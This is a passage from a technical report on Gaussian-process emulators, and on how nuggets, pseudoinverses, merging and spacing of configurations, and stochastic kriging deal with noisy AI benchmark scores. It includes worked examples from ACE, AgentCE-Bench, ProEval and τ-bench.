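| Optimisation program | 20 | 85% | 73% | 43% | 23% |
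| Rocket booster | about 150 | 92% | 87% | 75% | 57% |
| Rocket booster, split model | about 150 | 90% | 76% | 76% | 52% |

The nugget improved average coverage in every case, but by only three to five percentage points for the exponential function, the Friedman function and the standard booster emulator. The improvement was largest for the two programs that can settle on a wrong solution and for the sine wave, where the interpolating emulator's intervals contained the true value over as little as 6.5% of the input space.

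The model in the last row of the table divides the input space into regions and fits a separate Gaussian process in each. This should handle the change at the speed of sound, yet coverage without a nugget fell from 87% to 76%. Correcting for non-stationarity therefore did not remove the need for a nugget. A likely reason is that each regional emulator still had to pass through the bad runs.

An emulator can have high coverage without being accurate, because very wide intervals also cover the truth. Gramacy and Lee don't report the widths of their intervals, which include the nugget's variance and are therefore wider everywhere, even at the tested points. Gramacy and Lee also report Mahalanobis distances, which were typically much smaller with the nugget, but wide intervals improve this measure too.

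### What smoothing can hide

The main objection to estimating the nugget is that the emulator can mistake a real feature for noise. With only ten points from the sine wave, for example, it can smooth over an output inside the dip. Its wider intervals may then include the true value, but its prediction would miss the dip. A tester looking for the one token budget at which a model behaves dangerously would want to find such a feature.

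Gramacy and Lee accept that some applications call for interpolation, but say that in their experience it has often disappointed with real simulators. Pepelyshev offers a compromise for exact outputs. He fits an emulator with a nugget, then adds back its errors at the tested points, weighting each error by the inverse square of its distance from the point being predicted. The nugget still improves the length-scale estimate, and the final surface passes through the data. With noisy evaluation scores, however, adding back the errors would also put the noise back into the predictions.

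A single nugget also assumes equal noise at every configuration. In *Nugget (homogeneous noise)*, the documentation for the software library libKriging recommends a single nugget for simulators whose run-to-run variability is constant. Evaluation scores often break this assumption, because a pass rate near 50% varies more from sample to sample than one near 100%.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

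Recent work on exact simulators gives the critics some support. Mutoh, Booth and Stallrich (2025), in *Revisiting Penalized Likelihood Estimation for Deterministic Computer Experiments*, fitted an emulator to eight evenly spaced points from a standard test function. With the nugget fixed at 10⁻⁵, maximum likelihood gave the shortest length-scale the search allowed, and the emulator was useless between the points. Estimating the nugget barely changed the length-scale and made the fit worse at the tested points. On four other functions, with only 10 or 15 runs each, estimating the nugget had "highly variable performance", sometimes better than a carefully tuned alternative and sometimes much worse.

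Mutoh and colleagues prefer to fix the nugget at 10⁻⁵ and penalise short length-scales, choosing the strength of the penalty by cross-validation. They tested this on a piston-noise simulator that takes 24 hours per run, with 12 runs for fitting and 100 for checking. With their more cautious selection rule, the penalised emulator beat ordinary maximum likelihood in all 100 random divisions of the data. However, they object to estimating the nugget only when outputs are exact, and they say that stochastic simulators require the nugget to be estimated.

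Rivera (2026) studies noisy outputs in *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification*. He simulated functions with two inputs and added noise equal to a nugget of 0.1. He fitted an emulator that estimated the nugget but always used the Gaussian function, even when the true process was rougher. The table shows how often the emulator's 95% intervals contained the true underlying value at three untested points, over 1,000 repeats on a regular grid.

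| True correlation function | Coverage, 36 runs | Coverage, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 91–92% | 94–95% |
| Matérn 5/2 | 84–90% | 88–91% |
| Matérn 3/2 | 76–86% | 82–86% |
| Matérn 1/2 | 62–75% | 63–69% |

Estimating the nugget worked well when the correlation function was right. When it was wrong, the emulator treated some of the real short-range variation as noise, which inflated the nugget and made the intervals for the underlying value too narrow. In the roughest case, nearly tripling the number of runs didn't help.

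This seems to contradict Gramacy and Lee, who recommend a nugget partly as protection against a wrong correlation function. The difference may be that their intervals include the nugget's variance, and so still allow for real variation that the emulator mistakes for noise, while Rivera's exclude it. If the prediction errors are roughly normal, adding only the true noise variance to Rivera's intervals would raise coverage in the roughest case with 100 runs to about 89%. An estimated nugget therefore gives more protection to a tester predicting the result of a fresh run than to one estimating the underlying score.

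Rivera's own solution is to hold out some runs, compare the actual errors with the stated variance, and widen the intervals accordingly. With 100 runs, this raised coverage in the roughest case to between 86% and 88%, but it made the intervals too wide when the correlation function was right, with 99% coverage.

Most engineers still describe the nugget as they did before Gramacy and Lee's work. *Design of Experiments for Emulations* (2025) says that emulators of deterministic simulators usually include a small one to avoid a singular matrix. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) gives stochastic output and numerical need as two common reasons for including one. A nugget is much less controversial when each output is an average over random repeats. *Sample correlation adjustments for robust Multi-fidelity Monte Carlo under limited pilot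 sampling* (2026) adds one for this reason, noting that such averages have approximately normal errors. An evaluation score averaged over many test problems closely resembles such an output.

### The four errors in AI evaluations

None of this work discusses AI evaluations, but each of Gramacy and Lee's four errors has a counterpart there.

Benchmarks are biased in that their scores differ from performance in real use. For example, AgentCE-Bench's planning puzzles may be easier than planning a real week for someone who keeps changing their mind. If so, the scores are too high across the whole grid, and a nugget won't correct them. A nugget can help with irregular errors, such as mistakes by ACE's automatic check of its problems. These errors act like noise in the scores if they are more common in some capabilities than others for no systematic reason.

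Non-stationarity is likely wherever a setting has a threshold. Suppose an agent needs about 20,000 tokens to finish a task. Its score would be near zero with any smaller budget, rise steeply around 20,000 and then level off. A length-scale short enough for the rise would be too short for the flat regions. A nugget would keep the jump from distorting the emulator's fit, but would also blur the threshold, which the tester may want to locate. Extra runs near the threshold would be more useful.

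The correlation function is even more doubtful for language than for physical inputs. If it is based on distances in ACE's t-SNE map, two unrelated capabilities could count as neighbours. A nugget would reduce the damage, but Rivera's results suggest that the stated uncertainty about the underlying scores could still be much too small.

Repeatable scores that behave like noise are probably the closest match. Even if testers fix the random seed used to sample a model's answers, changing one word of the prompt may change the answer, much as a small change of input changes the output of Gramacy and Lee's program. A web search that times out during an agent's run resembles their variant, because the stored result remains a failure no matter how often someone reads the log.

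## The view that close configurations are redundant data, to be merged or spaced apart

The dispute over the nugget is about what to add to the covariance matrix for a fixed set of tested configurations. Mohammadi, Le Riche and colleagues (2016), in *An analytic comparison of regularization methods for Gaussian Processes*, focus instead on the runs themselves. If the matrix is singular, some runs repeat information from others, at least under the chosen correlation function. An engineer can merge those runs, discard the repeated information, or avoid collecting it. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote about deterministic computer experiments, so the AI examples below extend their results to a new setting.

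### Redundant points

Suppose R has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, with eigenvector w. Then the weighted sum Σ wᵢf(xᵢ) has zero variance under the model, so the tester can calculate any score in it from the others. Mohammadi and colleagues call such points redundant. Formally, points i and j are redundant if entry (i, j) of WWᵀ is not zero, where the columns of W are the perpendicular, unit-length eigenvectors of R with eigenvalue zero. The degree of redundancy is the number of points the tester must delete to make R invertible.

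Repeated runs of one configuration are the simplest case. Two runs give R two identical columns, and w is proportional to (1, −1). Three runs have a degree of redundancy of two.

Redundant points don't have to be close together. Under an additive correlation function, for example, the effects of the settings add up, so any three scores from the four AgentCE-Bench cells with 5 or 7 hidden slots and 19 or 21 decoys determine the fourth. For these cells, w is (1, −1, −1, 1)/2, and its eigenvalue is exactly zero, compared with 0.00006 under the Gaussian function. Only 6 + 9 − 1 = 14 of the 54 cells in the full grid supply independent information. Similarly, a periodic function makes two points redundant if they are exactly one period apart.

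All of this depends on the correlation function being right. Mohammadi and colleagues note that if the real outputs aren't additive, deleting any of the four corners loses information.

### The pseudoinverse

An ordinary inverse divides each component of the data by its eigenvalue, which is impossible when the eigenvalue is zero. The Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse divides by the positive eigenvalues and drops the other components:

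ŷ(x*) = μ + Σ (vᵀr) · vᵀ(y − μ**1**) / λ, summed over the eigenvectors v with λ > 0

At a repeated point, the prediction is the average of the observed outputs. In one of Mohammadi and colleagues' examples, four runs at the same point gave 1.5, 4, 7 and 7.5, and the fitted curve passes through their average, 5. For other redundant points, the pseudoinverse gives the values closest to the data among those the model allows. If an AI model passed 4, 3, 3 and 3 of the six puzzles in each of the four AgentCE-Bench cells, the additive emulator would change its scores from 67%, 50%, 50% and 50% to 62.5%, 54%, 54% and 46%.

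The emulator's stated variance is zero at every tested point, however much the runs there differ. In the example with four runs, the emulator predicts 5 with zero variance, although the outputs ranged from 1.5 to 7.5.

Adding a nugget δ changes the formula only by replacing λ with λ + δ. The emulator's predictions and variances therefore approach those given by the pseudoinverse as δ shrinks to zero, and its variances are never smaller than the pseudoinverse's.

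### Why exact repeats do no harm by themselves

It is surprising that the nugget formula has no term for the zero eigenvalues. Inverting R + δI divides the component along w by δ, which should magnify it enormously when δ is tiny. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that this component never reaches the prediction:

1. The sum S = Σ wᵢf(xᵢ) has zero variance, because Rw = 0.
2. For any untested configuration x* and any number γ, the variance of f(x*) + γS, divided by the process variance, is 1 + 2γ·rᵀw.
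3. If rᵀw were not zero, a large enough γ of the opposite sign would make this variance negative, which is impossible.
4. So rᵀw = 0. The correlations with any new point are orthogonal to w, and the magnified component is multiplied by zero.

If a tester runs the same prompt twice and gets 0.70 and 0.72, these scores affect predictions for other prompts only through their average, even with a very small nugget. The damage to predictions comes from configurations that are nearly but not exactly identical, such as two prompts 0.001 apart.

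To cover such cases, the pseudoinverse needs a cutoff below which it treats an eigenvalue as zero. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest dividing the largest eigenvalue by the highest acceptable condition number, for example 10⁸. For those two prompts, the condition number is only 2 million, so the pseudoinverse drops no eigenvalues and still predicts 850%. As the prompts move closer, the prediction climbs to about 5,600% at a distance of 0.00014, where the condition number reaches 10⁸. Just below that distance, the pseudoinverse drops the small eigenvalue and the prediction falls to 71%. The smallest nugget that meets the same limit avoids this jump but still predicts about 4,000% at a distance of 0.0001. Like the lower bound on the nugget, a cutoff chosen for numerical stability is too low for noisy scores.

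### Measuring the disagreement

Mohammadi and colleagues propose a measure of how badly the data contradict the model. With a process mean of zero, it is

discrepancy = ‖y − ŷ‖² / ‖y‖²

where ŷ lists the pseudoinverse's predictions at the tested points. It is 0 when the model can fit every output and 1 when it can fit none of the data. It takes one pseudoinverse to compute, while estimating a nugget takes a whole likelihood search.

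One of their examples has six points, two of them only 0.00001 apart with outputs of 3 and 9. The pseudoinverse predicts 6 at both, which gives a discrepancy of 18/139, or 0.13. (The paper reports 0.36, the square root of this.) For the same data, maximum likelihood gives an estimated noise variance of 7.06 and cross-validation gives 1.75. In a second example, with an additive function and additive outputs, the discrepancy is zero and the estimated noise variance falls to its imposed minimum of 10⁻¹². Changing one output from −2 to 2 raises the estimate to 1.91.

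A weakness of the measure for evaluation scores is that it depends on the assumed mean, which the tester subtracts first. If two runs of one prompt score 0.70 and 0.72, the measure is 0.0002 with an assumed mean of zero and 1 with an assumed mean of 0.71. It also doesn't compare the disagreement between runs with the noise that the tester should expect.

Mohammadi and colleagues prove that if the outputs at repeated points spread further apart while their averages stay the same, the estimated nugget (the most likely noise variance) never falls. The proof holds the length-scale and process variance fixed. The spread then enters the likelihood only as a total divided by the noise variance, so a larger total makes small noise variances less plausible. In the earlier example of four pairs of prompts, doubling every gap would raise the estimated noise variance from 15 to 60, even if the process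 variance were re-estimated.

Mohammadi and colleagues recommend the nugget when the engineer knows that the noise is the same everywhere. Without that knowledge, the choice between the nugget and the pseudoinverse hardly matters if the discrepancy is small. If the discrepancy is large but confined to a few points, a nugget spreads the extra uncertainty over the whole input space, while the pseudoinverse ignores it. OptunaHub's software page for its *Heteroscedastic Gaussian-Process Sampler* describes the nugget's problem, in which a single noise parameter has to account for the noise of one bad region, so uncertainty rises everywhere and the search wastes tests. The sampler uses a separate noise variance for each point instead.

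### Replacing a cluster by a mean and a variance

Mohammadi and colleagues' own proposal, the distribution-wise Gaussian process, also allows each point its own variance. It replaces all the runs at one location with their average and their empirical variance. Let R now contain only the k distinct locations, ȳ their averages, and Γ a diagonal matrix of their variances. With a mean of zero,

ŷ(x*) = rᵀR⁻¹ȳ

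s²(x*) = σ²(1 − rᵀR⁻¹r) + rᵀR⁻¹ΓR⁻¹r

The matrix is smaller, so the computation grows with the cube of k instead of the cube of the number of runs. At a tested location, the emulator returns exactly the average and variance the engineer observed there.

To compare the methods, suppose four runs of one configuration score 60%, 65%, 75% and 80%. The process mean is 50%, the process standard deviation is 25 points and the nugget is 0.1. The last column is for 100 runs with the same average and spread.

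| Method | Prediction, 4 runs | Standard deviation, 4 runs | Standard deviation, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudoinverse | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Nugget | 69.5% | 3.9 points | 0.8 points |
| Distribution-wise | 70% | 7.9 points | 7.9 points |

Mohammadi and colleagues present the constant 7.9 as an advantage because the emulator preserves the spread of the outputs. That figure is right for a tester who wants to know how much single runs vary, but it is much too wide for the underlying score, since 100 runs determine the average to within about 0.8 points. The distribution-wise model also understates the uncertainty at locations with a single run, because they have no empirical variance and the model treats the run as exact. In an evaluation where most configurations run once, it would interpolate most of the noise.

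Terenin and colleagues avoid both faults by giving each merged point the single-run noise variance divided by the number of runs in its cluster. They prove that this is equivalent to an ordinary Gaussian process with noise, with every run moved to the centre of its cluster. Merging exact repeats this way therefore loses nothing if the noise variance is known, and it gives the same figures as the nugget row of the table. The two prompts that scored 0.70 and 0.72 become one point at 0.71, with no false slope.

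Merging configurations that are similar but not identical introduces error. If two configurations have true scores that differ by Δ, and each observed score has noise variance v, the average estimates either true score with a mean squared error of v/2 + Δ²/4, compared with v for the separate scores. Merging is more accurate when Δ is less than √2 times the noise standard deviation. For example, ACE's two epsilon-delta capabilities have about 100 problems each. Near a score of 50%, the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, so merging them would help if their true scores differed by less than about 7 points.

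### Why ProEval's matrix is singular without close questions

Merging neighbours can't repair a matrix whose redundant points are not neighbours. ProEval's score features, which come from earlier models' results, are an example.

In the invented case with five earlier models, models 1 and 2 failed question A, and models 3 and 4 failed question C. Suppose model 5 alone failed another question, D, so that every earlier model failed exactly one of the three. The covariance is −0.2 between A and C, and −0.1 between D and each of the others. No two questions are alike, but the three rows of the covariance matrix add up to zero.

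Without noise, the emulator predicts with no uncertainty that a new model will also fail exactly one of the three questions. If the new model fails both A and C, the emulator predicts a score of −1 for D with zero variance, although a pass scores 0 and a failure scores 1. If the tester then runs D and the model fails it too, the prediction computed with the pseudoinverse is one third for each question, again with zero variance, although all three observed scores are 1. With a noise variance of 0.3, the prediction for D after the first two failures is −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.39.

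The same limit applies to any number of models. Huang and colleagues subtract the average over the N earlier models from each question's scores, so the N features of a question always add up to zero. The features therefore span at most N − 1 dimensions, and the noise-free covariance matrix has rank at most N − 1. With 15 source models the rank is at most 14, so the matrix is singular once the tester has run any 15 questions.

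ProEval's experiments include enough tests to make the matrix singular. With a budget of 1% of the questions, seven of the nine benchmarks allow about 15 tests or more. Two of the 16 models can't process images, so on the image benchmarks DIVE and GQA a new model has at most 13 sources, and the limit is 12 tests. On GSM8K, the budget is 13 tests, but grouping similar models removes at least two sources for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which lowers the limit to at most 12. With a group of three models, the smallest that ProEval accepts, the third question would make the matrix singular.

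Noise prevents numerical failure. The quick-start example in Huang and colleagues' published code sets the noise variance to 0.3 for 50 questions, above the maximum variance of a pass-or-fail score (0.25). With 15 source models, this setting would keep the condition number of the matrix that ProEval inverts below 50.

The effect on the stated uncertainty is harder to remove. The score-feature model assumes that a new model's departures from the average are a weighted mixture of the earlier models' departures. Without noise, 14 independent questions would determine all the weights, and the emulator would report zero variance for every other question in the benchmark. Noise makes the weights uncertain but doesn't allow for new patterns of failure. If a new model fails a family of questions for a reason that no earlier model shared, the emulator treats each failure as independent noise and leaves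 it out of the variance of the benchmark average, so the intervals can be too narrow. Huang and colleagues measure the error of their estimates but not the coverage of their intervals, so the size of this effect is unknown. A second covariance function based on the wording of the questions would allow for new patterns, but spacing the questions out would not.

### How far apart configurations need to be

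Spacing does help when the correlation function is based on distance. Terenin and colleagues prove that a minimum separation between points keeps the condition number below a constant for the Gaussian and all Matérn functions. The largest eigenvalue can't exceed the matrix's largest row sum, which is limited because only so many separated points can fit near any one point. A theorem from interpolation theory shows that the smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero. Conversely, Terenin and colleagues prove that if a tester keeps adding points without noise, the condition number can stay bounded only if the points keep a minimum separation.

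But the constant can be enormous. For the Gaussian function on an infinite line of points spaced h apart, it is roughly ½ exp(π²ℓ²/2h²), and for a square grid over two settings it is the square of that value. The table gives these limits and the uncertainty halfway between two noise-free tests.

| Spacing, in length-scales | Condition number, one setting | Condition number, two settings | Standard deviation halfway between two tests, as a share of the process's |
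|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 3 | 59% |
| 1 | 70 | 4,800 | 17% |
| 1/2 | 2 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 4% |
| 1/3 | 10¹⁹ | 10³⁸ | 2% |

A spacing of one length-scale is safe even in single precision and still allows fairly good predictions between the tests. Half a length-scale is too close for double precision on a large grid over two settings. But the tester has to choose the spacing before knowing the length-scale. If the fitted length-scale is three times as long as expected, the covariance matrix of a well-spaced design becomes nearly singular.

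Terenin and colleagues use a cover tree to select representative points from a large data set. The tree starts with one ball around all the data and repeatedly covers the data with balls of half the radius. At each level, the centres are at least one radius apart and every data point lies within one radius of a centre. If the fitted length-scale grows, the engineer can switch to a coarser level.

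One test used land temperatures in East Africa. Methods that enforce separation had much better condition numbers than a random subset and were no less accurate for the same number of points. Ordinary K-means clustering, which could be used to pick one capability from each group, was among the worst methods for both accuracy and stability. Coarser spacing gave blurrier maps and larger errors. With the finest spacing, which left 6,851 points, a standard method in single precision needed more jitter than its software's default, while the merged-cluster method needed none and was slightly less accurate. On power-plant data with four inputs, separation still improved stability, but no method predicted clearly better than a random subset.

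An engineer who can choose the points freely can spread them out before the first run with a space-filling design, such as a maximin Latin hypercube. For later stages, Mohammadi and colleagues also mention fitting the emulator to an evenly spread subset of existing runs and choosing new points far from all the old ones. Only these two later methods apply when a tester has a fixed list of capabilities or questions and can't place points freely.

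Refusing candidates that are too close requires a definition of closeness. Distance between texts is a poor choice, because the matrix depends on correlations. It is better to refuse a candidate when the existing tests leave almost none of its noise-free variance unexplained. This rule would reject the second of two near-identical prompts. It would also reject question D after A and C, although a distance rule would accept D.

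### What merging and spacing throw away

In that example, question D is the only one of the three that could show that the emulator is wrong. A new model that fails A and C breaks the pattern that every earlier model followed, but the noise-free emulator can still fit those two results by predicting −1 for D. A rule against redundant tests therefore excludes exactly the tests whose results the emulator predicts with certainty.

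Close pairs also reveal the noise. If the tester in the four-pair example had kept only one prompt from each pair, the four remaining prompts would be so far apart that the emulator would treat their scores as independent. The likelihood would then depend only on the sum of the process variance and the noise variance, and no amount of computation could separate the two. Running the same prompt again measures what Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls prediction noise, the variation between answers to one question. But it can't show whether a slight rewording changes the result. Testing that requires two prompts that are close but not identical.

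Wide spacing can also miss a sharp change, such as the agent's threshold at about 20,000 tokens. If the tester keeps token budgets at least 5,000 apart, the results can at best narrow the threshold to a 5,000-token range, and the tester can't add runs inside that range to locate it more precisely.

A tester can avoid much of this loss by using close pairs to estimate the noise and check for sharp changes before merging them. If the scores within a cluster differ by no more than the noise would explain, the tester can then merge the cluster for prediction, using Terenin and colleagues' rule of dividing the noise variance by the number of runs.

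## Whether evaluation scores are noisy enough to settle the matter

A tester who wants to merge close configurations must know how much their scores would differ by chance. The dispute over the nugget depends on the same figure, because the case for a minimal nugget assumes noise-free outputs. For a pass-or-fail evaluation, the tester can calculate most of the noise from the scores and the number of tasks.

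### From a pass rate to a nugget

Suppose a model would pass a share p of all the tasks that could test a capability, and the tester draws m of them at random. Each result is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its mean is p, and the mean of its square is also p, so its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging m independent results divides this by m, and dividing again by the process variance σ² gives the nugget:

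noise variance = p(1 − p) / m

δ = p(1 − p) / (m σ²)

ACE has an average of 109 problems per capability. At a pass rate of 90%, the noise variance is 0.09/109, or about 0.0008, so the standard deviation is 2.9 percentage points. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard deviation is 4.8 points.

The process variance is estimated from the spread of scores between capabilities. Across 55 of the 78 capabilities for which Afkanpour and colleagues publish o3-mini's scores, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.20. The average of p(1 − p) is then about 0.15, so the average noise variance is 0.0014. Subtracting this from the observed variance of 0.04 gives a process variance of about 0.039. The nugget is then about 0.035.

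With 78 capabilities, this nugget keeps the condition number below about 2,200, however tightly the capabilities cluster and however long the length-scale is. That is far below both Ranjan and colleagues' threshold of e²⁵, or about 72 billion, and the limit of about 8 million for single precision. ACE would need about 400,000 problems per capability for this bound to reach the single-precision limit, and about 3.5 billion for it to reach e²⁵.

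Accounting for the same noise removes the false slope. For the two prompts that scored 0.70 and 0.72 on 100 problems each, the formula gives a nugget of 0.034 if the process standard deviation is 25 points. With this nugget, the prediction at distance 0.5 falls from 850% to 71%.

Evaluations with fewer tasks need a much larger nugget. Each AgentCE-Bench configuration has only six puzzles, so the noise has a standard deviation of 20 points when the score is near 50%. With a process standard deviation of 25 points, the nugget is 0.67. In the example where a model passed five of six puzzles at 11 hidden slots, this nugget lowers the prediction for 15 hidden slots from 77% to 66%.

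The formula understates the noise if the tasks are not independent. Afkanpour and colleagues had o4-mini write several problems in response to each prompt, and some of the problems referred to earlier ones. If the problems came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same group, the noise variance would triple and the nugget would be about 0.11. A nugget that large would make the matrix even easier to invert, but a tester who used 0.035 instead would smooth too little.

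### How much a rerun changes the score

The formula p(1 − p)/m includes noise from both the random draw of tasks and the randomness in the model's answers. Running the same tasks again changes only the answers.

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran one configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on 15 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. It scored 0.733 the first time and 0.867 the second. Thirteen tasks had the same outcome in both runs, and the other two changed from fail to pass.

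The run-to-run variance of a single task is half the rate at which two runs disagree. Two of the 15 tasks changed result between runs, so the variance is about 1/15 per task. Dividing by 15 tasks gives a noise variance of 0.0044 for the score, or a standard deviation of 6.7 points. The full sampling noise at a pass rate of 80% is 10.3 points, so variation in the model's answers accounts for roughly 40% of the variance and the choice of tasks for the rest. This split is only a rough guide, because two changed results are very little evidence.

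Zhang and colleagues compared four scaffolds on these tasks. The largest effect of changing the scaffold was 0.267, only twice the change from rerunning one configuration, so they present the comparison as an estimate rather than a test.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) measured rerun noise on a much larger scale in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*. They gave coding agents four scientific problems, each with a specialist model the agent could run. They varied the information given to the agent, its reasoning, the instructions to check its work, the time limit and the size of the underlying Qwen3.5 model. This made 432 configurations per problem, and they ran each one five times.

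They report the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between configurations. If that share is s, the nugget for a single run is (1 − s)/s, and the nugget for an average of five runs is a fifth of that.

| Problem | Share of variance from configurations | Nugget, one run | Nugget, five-run average | Configurations that finished in only some runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redshift of galaxies | 33% | 2.0 | 0.40 | 40% |
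| Astronomy questions | 29% | 2.4 | 0.48 | 18% |
| DNA promoter regions | 48% | 1.1 | 0.22 | 36% |
| RNA folding | 46% | 1.2 | 0.24 | 72% |

A nugget of 1.1 or more would keep the condition number for all 432 configurations below 400. At that level, the problem is that one run gives the tester little information. Wiedmann and colleagues aim for a reliability of 0.8, which corresponds to a nugget of 0.25 and takes four to ten runs per configuration, depending on the problem.

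These figures exclude noise from the choice of test items, because every run used the same items. The redshift problem has only 20 galaxy images, so its scores would probably vary more if the images also changed between runs.

A single nugget also describes this noise badly. Unfinished runs have no score, and an emulator fitted only to finished runs would ignore them. On the redshift problem, more than half of the finished runs did not score clearly above a trivial answer. But when the agent had full instructions, every finished run reproduced the specialist model's result, so the average score was 0.753 at every time limit. One nugget for the whole problem would be far too large for those configurations and too small for many others.

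### Scores with no noise, or none that the tester can see

Setting a model's temperature to zero makes it always output the most probable next word, which should remove run-to-run noise on a fixed set of questions.

This is hard to achieve in practice. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to zero, but their two τ-bench runs still differed. For two of the models in their main experiments, GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, the provider's interface rejected the temperature setting.

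Scores can also be exact because the model has little influence on them. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. In the original version, the scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results, so seven models produced byte-for-byte identical submissions. An emulator could safely interpolate such scores, but they would measure the scaffold rather than the model.

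Scores of 0% or 100% are a more common and more dangerous exception. A tester doesn't know the true pass rate p and usually substitutes the observed one, so the estimated noise is exactly zero when the model passes or fails every task.

This matters most for rare safety failures. If a model behaves dangerously in 1% of cases, a tester who runs 100 cases has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. The estimated noise would then be zero, although the true standard deviation of the measured failure rate is about 1 percentage point, as large as the failure rate itself. An emulator that used this estimate would predict a failure rate of zero at this configuration with no uncertainty, even though 100 passes are reasonably consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

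ACE contains a cluster of such scores. All five models in its detailed table scored 100% on natural deduction, predicate logic, proof by contradiction and proof by induction, possibly because the grading was too lenient. These four capabilities are in the same area, so they are probably close together on the map. If the tester estimated the noise separately for each capability, all four would have a nugget of zero, and the matrix could again be nearly singular. Equal scores would not create a false slope, but the emulator would understate its uncertainty near those capabilities.

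A simple fix is to add one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure before calculating the noise. With no failures in 100 tests, the assumed failure rate becomes 1/102, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. Another fix is to calculate the noise from the average pass rate of similar configurations.

If the true failure rates average 1% and differ between configurations by a standard deviation of half a percentage point, 100 tests per configuration give a nugget of about 4. With this realistic level of noise, the matrix is very easy to invert, but rare failures are still hard to emulate because each score contains little information about its own configuration and even less about others.

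### Configurations tested on the same tasks

A nugget on the diagonal assumes that the errors at different configurations are independent. ACE roughly meets this assumption because each capability has its own problems. But a tester comparing prompts or scaffolds normally runs the same tasks for all of them, as Zhang and colleagues did with their 15 tasks. If those tasks are unusually easy, every score is too high.

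If k scores each have noise variance v and their errors have correlation c, then

variance of their average = v · [1 + (k − 1)c] / k

Suppose a tester runs ten nearly identical prompts on the same 100 tasks, each with a pass rate of 70%, and the errors in their scores have a correlation of 0.8. Each score has a standard error of 4.6 points. An emulator with an independent nugget would give the average of the ten scores a standard error of 1.4 points. The true standard error is 4.1 points, 2.9 times as large, so running nine more prompts after the first adds very little information about the general pass rate.

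A correlation of 0.8 means that two of these prompts have different outcomes on about eight tasks in 100. The two τ-bench runs had a lower correlation, about 0.65, but even that would make the true standard error 2.6 times the stated one. Terenin and colleagues' rule would merge the prompts and divide the noise variance by ten, which leads to the same overconfidence.

The tester can correct for this by replacing the diagonal noise matrix with a full covariance matrix. *Sparse Polynomial Chaos Expansion for Universal Stochastic Kriging* (2024) writes simulation noise in this general form. For pass-or-fail tasks, the entry for two configurations is

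(share of tasks that both pass − product of their pass rates) / m

This correction reduces the nugget's numerical protection. For differences between the prompts, the effective nugget is (1 − c) times the original, or a fifth of it when the correlation c is 0.8. In the two-prompt example, a nugget of 0.034 becomes 0.007, which still brings the prediction down to 71%. As the correlation approaches 1, both the protection and the noise in the gap between the scores disappear.

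Using the same tasks therefore makes comparisons more accurate. If the two prompts that scored 0.70 and 0.72 had separate sets of 100 tasks, the gap between their scores would have a standard error of 6.5 points. With the same tasks and a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would be 2.9 points. Simulation engineers use this effect when they run different designs with the same random inputs, a technique called common random numbers.

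A tester who wants to know which prompt works best should run every prompt on the same tasks. A tester who wants to predict the general level of performance should draw a separate random sample of tasks for each configuration, if the benchmark is large enough. If the tester cares only about those 100 tasks, their difficulty is part of what the score measures and not an error.

### Stochastic kriging and uneven noise

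Engineers with noisy simulators have developed emulators that allow for different noise at each configuration. Stochastic kriging, which Ankenman and colleagues introduced in 2010, treats each run as the sum of two parts: the underlying value at that configuration and random noise. *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (2020) calls uncertainty about the underlying values "extrinsic" and the run-to-run noise "intrinsic". If ȳ is the list of average scores, the prediction is

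ŷ(x*) = μ + σ²rᵀ(σ²R + Σ)⁻¹(ȳ − μ**1**)

The matrix Σ contains each configuration's noise variance divided by its number of runs. If these values are all equal, the formula is the same as for an ordinary nugget.

Using averages loses no information if the noise variances are known, as with Terenin and colleagues' merging rule. For ACE, the emulator can use a matrix with 78 rows instead of 8,529, which reduces the computation by a factor of about 1.3 million.

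Stochastic kriging estimates the noise at each configuration from repeated runs, and Ankenman and colleagues recommend at least ten. An ACE score easily meets this minimum because each problem counts as a run, but Wiedmann and colleagues' five runs per configuration fall short. In *Practical heteroskedastic Gaussian process modeling for large simulation experiments*, Binois, Gramacy and Ludkovski (2016) object that the method can't use a configuration with only one run, and that it estimates the noise separately from the length-scale.

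Their alternative is a heteroskedastic Gaussian process, whose noise varies between configurations. It fits a second Gaussian process to the logarithm of the noise variance, so that each configuration's noise estimate also draws on neighbouring configurations, and it estimates both processes together. It does not need repeated runs at every configuration. Because it models the logarithm, the fitted noise is never exactly zero, which should help with perfect scores unless all the neighbouring scores are perfect too.

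Uneven noise weakens the guarantee about the condition number. An equal nugget raises every eigenvalue by the same amount, but uneven noise is only guaranteed to raise each one by at least the smallest value in Σ. A cluster of nearly noise-free configurations can therefore leave the matrix nearly singular, even if every other score is very noisy. Wiedmann and colleagues' fully instructed redshift agents form such a cluster, with 108 configurations and practically no variation.

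These methods also usually assume normal noise, which suits an average over many problems, such as an ACE score. But *Prediction Intervals for Simulation Metamodeling* (2022) points out that standard stochastic kriging does not estimate the shape of the noise. The method would therefore describe the redshift runs poorly, since many of them either succeeded or failed badly.

### Repeating a test or trying a new configuration

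Repeating a test is wasteful if scores are exact, but it may be the best use of the next run if they are noisy. Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Replication or exploration?*, choose each new run to minimise the average variance of the emulator's predictions. They derive a noise level above which repeating an existing configuration is certain to be better than trying a new one. They also criticise the standard practice of running every configuration equally often, which they say leaves "plenty of room for improvement".

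A small example shows how the choice of the next test depends on the nugget. Suppose three configurations lie in a row. Neighbours have a correlation of 0.8 and the outer two 0.41, as the Gaussian function implies. The tester has run the middle one once. The table shows how much the next test would reduce the total variance of the three predictions, as a multiple of the process variance.

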